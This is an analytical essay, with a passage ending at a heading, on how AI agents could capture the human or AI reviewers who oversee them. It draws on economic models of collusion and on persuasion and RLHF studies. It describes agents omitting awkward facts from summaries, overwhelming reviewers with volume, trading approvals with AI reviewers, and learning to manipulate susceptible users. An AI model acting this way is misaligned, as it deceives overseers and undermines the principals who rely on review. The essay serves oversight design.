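# How AI agents can capture the people and AI systems that oversee them, and what prevents it

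## What it means for an overseer to be captured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task with many steps on its own, such as writing software, answering customers or paying invoices. Organisations that use agents usually have someone check the work before it takes effect. One way this check can fail is capture, in which the checker's decisions shift in the agent's favour over time without anything in the work to justify it.

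Suppose the same engineer reviews, every day, the changes an AI agent writes to her company's payments software. In the first weeks she runs the tests herself, asks why a change touches the login code, and sends back a good share of the work. Six months later she reads the agent's summary, finds it as clear as usual, and approves the change. One day she approves a change that skips a security check, which a colleague new to the job would have stopped. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists as one sign of failing review that the reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise, on the reasoning that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably given up reviewing.

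The company in this example is the principal, the party whose interests the review exists to protect. The AI system is the agent, and the engineer is the overseer. If the company allows appeals against a rejection, the senior engineer who hears them is an adjudicator. AI systems can also serve as overseers and adjudicators. For example, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) pairs an AI code author with an AI code reviewer and instructs the author to win approval for code that contains a security flaw.

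The engineer may be lenient because the agent has improved, because she is tired, because the agent has fooled her, or because she has come to see its work as its own summaries present it. Only the last is clearly capture, and scholars of government regulation have argued for decades about how to tell such cases apart.

### Regulators and the industries they regulate

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways. He wrote that the commission would become more inclined to take the railways' view as it grew older. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes the letter but warns that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and does not show that the prediction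 came true.

The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a theory in 1971. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. They may seek money from the state, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. His main example was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with long hauls had less to fear from them. The limits on four-wheel trucks were indeed looser in states with longer average rail hauls, and also in states with more trucks on farms and with better roads. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for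 six-wheel trucks. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it has become the standard reference for the idea.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss think this far too easy, because almost any regulation moves income from some people to others, and a search for winners will always find some. They define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

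- state what the public interest was, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few cases pass the test for capture. The best candidate Carpenter and Moss can name is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find the third point hard to prove.

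The first point is easier to establish for the company than for a government. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of enacted statutes as a stand-in for the public interest, and a company's written review policy can serve the same purpose. If the policy says that no change may bypass the security check, we can see that the engineer has departed from the policy without having to define the common good.

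Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new regulator. The distinction also applies to reviewers of AI agents. An engineer who approves one bad change but stops ten others is still worth having. But if she has in effect stopped checking, and her approvals lead the company to drop its other safeguards, the company may be worse off than if it had no reviewer and so no false assurance.

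### Capture without bribes

Older theories explained capture by material self-interest: bribes, budgets, and the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, found that this did not sufficiently explain the behaviour of American financial regulators in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. They generally adopted the positions that banks favoured, and many of them seem to have believed sincerely that freer financial markets were good for the public. To explain why this contested theory had persuaded so many regulators, Kwak proposed three channels of influence that work without payment.

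Shared identity is one way an overseer can be captured. People favour those they see as members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. Kwak cites an experiment in which Swiss army officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Similarly, a regulator who sees bankers as fellow professionals will tend to trust what they tell her.

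Status works in a similar way. In another experiment, the organisers named some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the crisis, banks had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists, and a regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had reason to rely on the status of the people who vouched for it.

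The third channel is relationships. People care what those they meet regularly think of them, and regulators meet the same lawyers and lobbyists for years. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not if they seldom shared shifts with her.

Kwak expects all three to matter most where the questions are technical and the evidence is disputed, since people then judge an argument by who makes it. This is plausible, but the experiments were on students, soldiers and cashiers, so applying their results to bank supervision is an inference, as Kwak acknowledges. He thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a given policy. He repeats this concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), on the grounds that regulatory decisions have too many causes at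 once.

Later research has defined the idea more precisely, but that difficulty remains. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, concludes that in established democracies the threat usually comes less from bribery than from subtle social processes. It groups these under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks, and lists 33 behavioural signs that researchers might use to look for them. Its definition covers social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the regulated party and push other viewpoints aside, and it does not mention intent. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, apply the same standard to cultural capture as to every other kind, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately caused it for their own benefit.

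### A definition for AI agents

A definition of capture by AI agents should not require intent. Suppose a developer trains an agent partly on whether reviewers approved its work. Across thousands of submissions, those that open with a short, confident summary and a friendly word pass slightly more often than equally good work without them, so training makes such openings more common. This can happen without any plan to influence reviewers. Customers can produce the same effect if they compare two agents by approval rate and keep the one that scores higher, whether its work is better or only easier to approve.

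Two findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, suggest that this is not only hypothetical. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, warns that training on people's short-term preferences may select features that seem beneficial at first but harm users in the long run. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the training and prompting techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. Neither finding comes from an agent with a standing reviewer, so applying them to oversight is an inference.

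Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions towards the agent's interest, without evidence in the cases to justify it. If an agent has no settled aims, its "interest" is whatever its instructions or training favour, which will often be approval.

Carpenter and Moss required proof of intent to protect against false accusations of capture. This definition does not require it, so it needs a counterfactual test instead. The test is whether an equally competent overseer with no history with this agent would have decided the same way on the same evidence. If so, the engineer is not captured, however often she approves.

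Counterfactuals are hard to establish in government. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, observes that influence can't be seen the way lobbying can, because it is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without the lobbying. No one can repeat the writing of a banking rule with officials who have never met a banker, but a company can give the engineer's old files to a fresh reviewer.

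Suppose a reviewer passed 95 of 100 changes from an agent, and fresh reviewers pass 80 of the same changes. The gap of 15 might only mean that she is lenient with everyone, so the company repeats the test with 100 changes from an agent whose work she seldom reviews. She passes 90 and fresh reviewers pass 80. Ten of the 15 points are therefore general leniency. The other five are associated with her history with the first agent, though a difference that small in so few cases could easily be chance.

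The fresh reviewers must also receive the agent's verified track record. If its last 500 changes caused no faults, the engineer may reasonably give that some weight, and without the record the comparison would misclassify that earned trust as capture. The test also misses any misleading summary that would persuade anybody, because it will persuade the fresh reviewers too. Only cases with a known right answer can reveal such summaries.

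### Error, deception and bribery

Honest mistakes don't consistently favour one side. Coglianese notes that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can, like capture, produce decisions that do, so a bad outcome does not prove capture. Fatigue is harder to distinguish from capture because it pushes reviewers towards approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how automation bias, the habit of over-trusting automated output, stops reviewers from keeping their own understanding of the task, and how a stream of approval requests wears them down until they approve by reflex. A reviewer in that state approves everyone's work, and a newcomer under the same load would soon do the same, so the remedy is to reduce the load. The distinction is unclear only if an agent's own behaviour creates the overload, as when industries overwhelm a regulator with complex submissions,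 a tactic Kwak discusses as "information capture".

A one-off deception works because the evidence is false. If the agent reports that all tests passed when two failed, a careful stranger with the same report and no other means of checking would also approve. Once the overseer discovers the lie, it corrects course. The trials in *Inter-Agent Influence* are closer to this than to capture, because each agent sends at most four messages before the reviewer must decide, which leaves no time for the agent and reviewer to develop a history.

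Unlike a sincerely captured overseer, one who takes a bribe knows that she is selling a decision and, as Kwak remarks, would accept a better offer from the other side. If she and the agent reach an understanding that benefits them both at the principal's expense, this is collusion, which economists have modelled formally. Sincere capture requires no bargain. The overseer believes that her favourable decisions are right, so a higher bid would not change them, and asking about her honesty would not reveal the capture, because she would answer truthfully.

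### Deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking

Gausen defines influence as an AI system getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Her team at the AI Security Institute divides this into three capabilities. Deception is the ability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is the ability to directly convince users to adopt beliefs or take actions, using true or false arguments. Relationship-seeking is the ability to produce output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

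In practice they combine. A system may lie to win someone over, or use the rapport it has built to persuade more effectively. Gausen also stresses that influence can grow with repeated exposure and depends on the person and the setting, so a test of the model's replies alone cannot measure it. The team has therefore run controlled experiments with about 16,000 people in games of deception, 77,000 in a study of persuasion, and 3,500 who talked with AI systems over a month. The month-long study is closest to the engineer's situation, although its participants were talking to a companion and had no work to approve or reject.

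### What carries over from regulators

Repeated contact and dependence on the supervised party for information both carry over to AI oversight. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may rely on what firms tell it and lack the means to review it sceptically. The engineer's position may be worse, because the agent writes the code, the summary of the code and often the tests. Status probably carries over too, since a reviewer who knows that the agent programs better than she does has a respectable reason to defer to it.

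Regulatory capture works partly through careers, but an AI agent can't capture its overseers that way. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists, according to a New York Times report that Kwak cites. Those still in office therefore had a motive to favor the industry and friends who lobbied for it. An AI agent has no job to offer and no such social ties. The company that sells it can offer jobs, but that is ordinary regulatory capture, with people on both sides. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI firms influence American AI policy in this ordinary sense.

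An agent may also exist in many copies. The trust the engineer formed with one copy extends to all of them, including a copy with different instructions or a new version under the old name. This weakens the comparison between agents described above, because she already has a history with the "different" agent if it runs on the same model and writes the same way.

Finally, a bank wants roughly the same things from year to year, so it can cultivate a regulator patiently. An agent may pursue only its current task and remember nothing afterwards, in which case any cultivation has to come from training or from notes that persist between tasks. Its behaviour may also change over time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that kept working towards their assigned goal while their decisions moved away from it, so the divergence showed in accumulated results and not in any one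 exchange. A principal likewise has to look for capture across months of decisions, because each approval may look reasonable on its own.

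## When a supervisor gains by siding with the agent

Economists have studied collusion more closely than other ways of siding with an agent, because they can treat it as a deal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) set out what became the standard model, which has three levels. The principal at the top pays for the work, the supervisor in the middle (the economists' word for an overseer) checks it, and the agent at the bottom does it. Tirole's examples range from a manager, a foreman and a worker to a restaurant owner, a maître d'hôtel and a waiter.

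### Who observes, who reports and who pays

The agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal can't see the choice. All three parties see an outcome, such as the delivery of goods. The supervisor also sees evidence (Tirole calls it primitive information) about the agent's effort, and sends the principal a report that may be false. The principal can make pay depend only on the outcome and the report, since those are all that the three parties observe in common.

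Suppose first that the principal also sees every payment between the supervisor and the agent. The principal can then easily get the truth by paying the supervisor the same wage whatever he reports, so that he gains nothing by lying. A cautious supervisor will also accept less pay if it is fixed, because he bears no risk. The principal can then reward or penalise the agent as if he had inspected the work himself. A fixed wage gives the supervisor no reason to tell the truth either, but Tirole notes that a tiny bonus for reporting faults would give him one.

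A supervisor can gain by siding with the agent once the agent can give him something that the principal cannot see. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that they arrive. The supervisor takes a sample and counts the faulty ones. He can report fewer than he found but not more, because the worker would challenge him to show the extra ones. Since the two can secretly share their pay, only the total matters to them. If the total is higher after a clean report, the supervisor will report no faults, whatever he found. If it is higher after a report of many faults, the worker has no reason to avoid making them. No pay scheme makes careful work worthwhile, so the supervisor is "completely useless" and the principal does best not to hire him.

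Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the principal can observe something else that tracks quality, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to press the worker. For the engineer who reviews an AI agent's payments code, that measure could be the faults that appear after release.

The 1986 article uses a different example, summarised in Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009). The agent is sometimes more productive than usual and wants to hide it so that he can do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, which he can suppress but cannot forge. The agent will share his gain with the supervisor to have the proof suppressed. The principal's best response is a contract that leaves the two nothing to gain from a deal. It pays the supervisor for disclosing the proof, and it makes the agent's pay less sensitive to results,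 which shrinks the agent's gain from hiding his productivity. Both measures cost the principal money, because a risk-averse supervisor wants compensation for uncertain pay and the agent works less hard. The principal loses nothing only if the supervisor is indifferent to risk.

In a later model, *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), the supervisor's value depends on how well he knows the agent's costs. He can report what he knows but cannot prove it. If he knows the costs exactly, he and the agent bargain perfectly and in effect become one party, which makes supervision worthless. If he knows them only roughly, he has to bargain with someone who knows more than he does, so some deals go wrong and the principal benefits. An AI overseer that is a copy of the agent may be close to the first case, because each could predict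 what the other knows and would accept.

### Payment without money

Tirole stresses that hidden transfers are mostly not money. A favour is weaker evidence of a deal than a bribe, because it usually has an innocent explanation. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking and by not taking complaints over his head. Defence contractors have taken the blame for officials' failures and have hired officials they dealt with, and a contractor can always say that it hired an official for his talent. Tirole also counts mutual affection and respect as transfers. Rewards need not be secret. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may do better to promise regulators jobs than to bribe them, because jobs publicly show that it rewards leniency.

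No court will enforce an agent's promise to repay a supervisor for a cover-up, so something else has to hold the deal together. In a short relationship, honour or a reluctance to hurt someone face to face may be enough. In a long one, each side can punish a breach the next time they meet. The agent also knows how it did the work, so it can tell whether the supervisor kept his side of the deal, while the principal may need a very long time to learn whether the supervisor is loyal. Tirole concludes that long relationships help coalitions form. He sees this as one reason organisations move supervisors between posts, hire outside consultants and keep journal referees anonymous. He offers these as casual observations, however, and does not measure whether rotation works.

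A supervisor may also have a reason to stay silent even if the agent does nothing to encourage it. Tirole suggests that a colonel who reports his regiment's failings may be admitting that he supervised it badly. The engineer is in the same position if she finds a flaw in code she approved last month.

Organisations also respond with impersonal rules. A foreman may have no authority to excuse a worker's absence, even if he is the only one who knows that the reason is good. The rule wastes his knowledge, but his superiors can easily check that he applied it. The company's rule that no change may bypass the security check works the same way, because the engineer can't trade away an exception she has no power to grant. However, the rule will sometimes block a harmless change.

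### When honesty pays

A simple inequality shows how strong the safeguards against collusion must be. Suppose the supervisor has found something that would harm the agent. Reporting it pays if

w + pF ≥ kB

B is what the agent gains if the finding never reaches the principal, and k is the share of that gain that can reach the supervisor. w is the supervisor's reward for an adverse report, p is the chance that the principal detects a suppressed finding, and F is the penalty for suppressing it. The left side is what the supervisor loses by staying silent, and the right side is the most the agent can offer for that silence.

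Let B = 100, k = 0.3, w = 10 and F = 100. The agent can pass at most 30 to the supervisor. An honest report earns the supervisor 10, so the expected penalty must be at least 20, which means p must be at least 0.2. If the agent's gain doubles to 200, p must be at least 0.5. If the gain stays at 100 but the heaviest penalty available is 20, the principal has to detect every suppressed finding. If the gain is 100 and only a tenth of it can reach the supervisor, the reward alone is enough and the principal doesn't need to check.

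Without penalties, the condition matches the one in Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published as a journal article in 1991). In their model, a regulatory agency may discover that a monopoly has low costs, and Congress relies on the agency to report it. If the agency keeps quiet, the firm can pose as a high-cost producer and keep the extra profit. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency the equivalent of one dollar, because entertainment is worth less to an official than its price and a bribe carries legal risk. The agency is honest if (1 + λ)w ≥ B. This is the same as w ≥ kB with k = 1/(1 + λ), so a k of 0.3 means the firm spends about $3.33 for every dollar of benefit it confers.

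Laffont and Tirole's model has no separate penalty term, because λ already includes the risk of sanctions. The penalty term can be derived from *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu 1994), which models a company's auditor. If the auditor is indifferent to risk and her pay does not depend on the company's results, she is honest when her bonus plus the expected fine at least equals the bribe. Combining the two models risks counting the same sanction twice, once in k and once in F.

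In Acemoglu's model, p is the chance that the bad project fails times the chance that the court then finds that the auditor hid something. Shareholders sue only if the project fails. If bad projects fail half the time and the court then catches four in ten of the auditors who hid something, p is 0.2, which is just enough in the example above. The same applies to the engineer if the company investigates only approvals that led to visible damage.

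Raising w has a drawback if the supervisor can invent findings as well as hide them, because a bonus for adverse reports then makes false alarms profitable. In one version of Acemoglu's model, the manager of a sound company has to pay the auditor as much as the bonus is worth to get the clean report the company deserves.

Laffont and Tirole therefore put more weight on reducing B. In their solution, Congress gives a firm that appears to have high costs weaker incentives to cut them, which sacrifices some efficiency but leaves a low-cost firm with less to gain by posing as a high-cost one. They also find that a second interest group does not necessarily balance the first. The firm wants Congress uninformed to protect its profit, and residents near the plant may want the same because a less informed Congress orders less output, which reduces pollution.

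### Exchanging favours

Supervisor and agent can also collude by keeping quiet about each other. In *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, Leppamaki (1997) models two members of an organisation who each learn something about the other that the principal would like to know. If both conceal it, both earn more than they would by telling the truth. No money changes hands, so nothing is lost in the transfer, and k in the inequality is 1. If each has a finding worth 100 to hide, and w and F stay at 10 and 100, the chance of detection must rise from 0.2 to 0.9 to deter them.

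This kind of collusion depends on whose reports the principal asks for. In Leppamaki's model, no collusion arises if only the supervisor reports on the agent, because the agent has no silence to offer in return. Asking the agent to report on the supervisor too may tell the principal more, but it also lets the two agree to keep quiet about each other. The principal should still use both reports when the supervisor and agent are alike, but does better to ignore the agent's report when the two reports differ enough in value.

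If a company lets AI agents rate their reviewers, or has two agents review each other's code, the two sides can trade favorable reviews. The extra information may still make these arrangements worthwhile, but the company should not treat mutual approval as two independent checks.

### Threats

An agent with nothing to offer its supervisor may still be able to harm them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who can retaliate against a monitor who reports him. The principal first commits to how often she will intervene with and without a complaint. The official then tells the monitor how he will retaliate if the principal intervenes, and decides whether to be corrupt. The monitor sees whether he is corrupt and either complains or stays silent.

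If the principal intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the monitor complained. The official can then threaten severe retaliation for any complaint. He never has to carry out the threat, because the monitor stays silent and the principal doesn't intervene. The principal receives no complaints, and she can't tell whether the official is honest or has scared the monitor into silence.

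The remedy is for the principal to intervene sometimes when no one has complained. The monitor can then plausibly deny having complained. The threat also becomes harder for the official to sustain, because an official who promised to retaliate after any intervention must sometimes retaliate against a monitor who kept quiet. The principal may also ignore some complaints, which keeps the rates of intervention with and without a complaint close enough together with fewer needless interventions. With the payoffs in the paper's main illustration, the best policy according to the formula is to intervene after half of all complaints and in about 5 per cent of cases without one.

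Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into how the principal records complaints. The monitor privately picks one of two lotteries with different odds of triggering an intervention, and the principal records only the result. Rahman's contract for monitors also uses randomness, but it assumes that the monitor and agent make no side deals.

The main real-world example is Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which oversaw the accounts of listed companies. Until 2004 it investigated only after complaints. It then began to examine some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints averaged 4 a year from 1999 to 2004 and 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. A company's own auditor is well placed to complain, and under the new policy an investigation no longer revealed that the auditor had done so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only suggestive,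 because other explanations could fit the numbers. The random interventions in their model can also burden honest agents, and they hide monitors who complain out of malice.

The engineer's company could apply the same idea to second reviews by sending a random share of her approvals for review, along with the cases where she raises an alarm. Then the agent and the team that runs it can't be sure whether a second review happened because she raised an alarm. They would know if alarms were the only trigger.

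Retaliation can be as mild as not renewing a contract. In another part of his paper, Acemoglu assumes that bribes are impossible. The auditor may still hide bad news, because the manager can replace her and she earns more from this client than she would elsewhere. The threat works only if shareholders do not take her dismissal as proof of bad news, so she must have other duties that she could have been dismissed for doing badly. Fines then control her better than bonuses, because a bonus gives her even more reason to keep the job.

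Something similar could happen if the team that runs an AI agent chooses the AI system that reviews it. A vendor whose reviewer rejects too much of the agent's work may lose the contract, so the vendor has a reason to make the reviewer more lenient, even if the agent and the reviewer never communicate about it.

### What the terms could mean for AI

These economists weren't writing about AI, so applying their terms to it is an inference. For an AI agent, B depends on what its instructions or training favour, which gives the company some control over it. If the company trains the agent on whether reviewers approve its code, every suppressed finding improves the agent's score, but the agent gains less from suppression if it is trained on whether the code works months later. The company can also make a rejection lead to a repair instead of a shutdown, though milder consequences give the agent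 less reason to avoid faults.

The value of k depends on who the overseer is. An AI agent usually can't pay a human reviewer, but it can make her job easier with quick fixes, tidy summaries and thanks. Two AI systems that take turns as author and reviewer can trade approvals with almost no loss, so k could be close to 1. If the overseer is a copy of the agent with the same aims, it may already count the agent's gain as its own, in which case no transfer is necessary.

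Penalties are harder to carry over to AI overseers. A human reviewer can lose a bonus or a job, but a threat deters an AI overseer only if the overseer takes future consequences into account and prefers to avoid them. A system that remembers nothing between tasks and does not care whether the company replaces it has an F of zero, however strict the company's policy.

The company can instead use w and F as scores in training. Lowering the score for each missed fault should make misses rarer, even if the system never weighs the risk of getting caught. Detection still matters, because training rewards a bad approval that no one notices and makes the next one more likely.

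### An overseer with nothing to confess

The condition for honest reporting assumes that the supervisor knows the truth and chooses whether to report it. Tirole takes the supervisor's information as given and studies only how the supervisor reports it, whereas sincere capture changes how the overseer understands the evidence.

Suppose the company keeps the numbers from the first example but sets p to 0.5, which easily satisfies the inequality. If the engineer knows that a change skips a necessary security check and is tempted to approve it in return for an easier working day, she would lose 60 by staying silent and gain at most 30, so she reports it. But suppose months of clear summaries have convinced her that this agent's code doesn't need the check. She then has no finding to suppress, and she expects no penalty because she thinks any second reviewer would agree with her. Raising F to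 1,000 would do little to change her decision.

A heavier penalty adds little once she is convinced, but penalties may still make her more careful before she makes up her mind, or lead her to ask for a second opinion. Detection is still useful because it lets the company reverse the approval and give the work to someone else.

Tirole lists affection among the hidden transfers, and an engineer may knowingly overlook a fault to spare an agent she likes. Liking the agent may also lead her to believe that its work is good, and the inequality does not cover that case.

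A company could get some idea of why its reviewers approve bad work by announcing more checks and heavier penalties, enough to satisfy the inequality. If bad approvals then fall, the reviewers were probably colluding or careless. If they don't, the reviewers may sincerely believe the work is sound, and the company will have to change how the agent's work reaches them or who reviews it.

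## Persuading and pressuring human reviewers

An agent can influence a reviewer the first time she reviews its work. It can argue for its work, choose which facts she sees, send her more than she can check, or make it unpleasant to say no. An agent that gets one bad approval this way can probably get more, although one alone is not yet capture.

### Argument, selection and volume

Suppose the payments agent proposes removing a check on refunds, and the engineer asks why. The agent replies that another service already makes the same check, so the duplicate only slows payments down. The engineer should verify this by looking at the other service, and approve the change if it is true. Argument is a normal part of review, and a change of mind is not in itself a warning sign.

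The agent can also mislead the engineer without making a false statement. Its summary may report that all 400 tests pass but omit that none of them involves a refund, which leaves her no false claim to check. The agent can also draft many explanations of one change, which few human programmers would do, and send her the most persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can choose among candidate replies this way, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters.

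The volume of material can overwhelm reviewers even if it doesn't persuade them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how this happens to American regulators, a problem she called information capture, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency that writes a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency overlooked an important one. But no similar requirement limits how long or technical a comment can be. Companies can submit more detail than the agency can easily handle, and groups that speak for the public drop out because they can't afford to keep up. The agency then has to work through the industry's material without critics who might have pointed out its errors.

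Code review has the same imbalance. An agent can write a 3,000-line change in minutes, and an engineer may need a day to read it properly. The company could refuse changes above a certain size, which would shift some of the work onto the agent. But the agent might split the change into ten small ones that each look harmless, so someone would still have to read them together.

Pressure can work without changing the reviewer's opinion. She may still doubt a change but approve it because the agent has submitted it for the fifth time, because other people seem to support it, or because she fears retaliation like that in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. A human colleague who pesters her spends his own time and risks his reputation. *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems do not tire or worry about their reputation as people do.

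### How persuasive current AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion by argument. Its four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

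The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. One group was made up of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second round, 43 of them received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

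| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems beat every human group by margins too large to be chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader reliably did better than the AI average. Among participants who began against the proposal, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

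The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information they give. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect, but this is a correlation between group averages. The restricted AI system was also both briefer and slower, so the experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more.

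Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A review that relies on the reviewer's sense of whether an explanation is honest may therefore miss false claims.

Tailoring a message to its reader may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but also a large 2025 study by Hackenburg's team that found only small effects.

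The fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect, and neither they nor the AI systems had a detectable effect on donations. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to produce the lasting shift that defines capture. But a reviewer makes her decision within minutes of reading the agent's case, so an effect that lasts an afternoon is long enough to influence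 it.

### What the experiments leave open

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were online volunteers giving opinions on public policy, where there is often no right answer. The study did not test trained reviewers deciding cases in their own field. The engineer can run the code. She also has a duty to look for faults, may have to answer for a bad approval, and has probably seen plausible explanations turn out to be wrong.

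Expertise may give some protection. In the experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. But knowing a fair amount about immigration policy is very different from having professional experience with payments software, so this difference is only weak evidence of how much expertise might protect a reviewer.

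Unlike the participants, the engineer knows that she is dealing with an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so this knowledge may make less difference than one would hope. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and working with an agent for a long time may change how much a reviewer trusts it.

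To act on this evidence, a company could limit the agent's explanations to a few sentences and require it to attach the test results. A length limit removed the AI systems' advantage over debaters, but the systems still persuaded people. The company would also have to make sure that the shorter explanations did not leave out awkward facts.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on human approval changes a model's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer people approve of. The researchers applied it to two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs, and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

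After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. On the reading task, the models had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to try, and the code was harder to read.

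The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time, though the same is true of many reviewers. Larger experiments on persuasion have since found that people can't readily tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which makes the result easier to believe. If reviewers approve false claims about as often as true ones, training on their approval won't favour the truth.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations included therapy-style chats, booking help and political questions. The models learned to manipulate users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and manipulate them,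 while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers tried the usual remedies, adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These helped in some settings, but in others they only made the manipulation more subtle. Standard tests for flattery and offensive content did not always detect the manipulation.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The updated model did not single out susceptible users, a behavior that Williams and colleagues observed only in simulation.

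### Why averages can hide a captured reviewer

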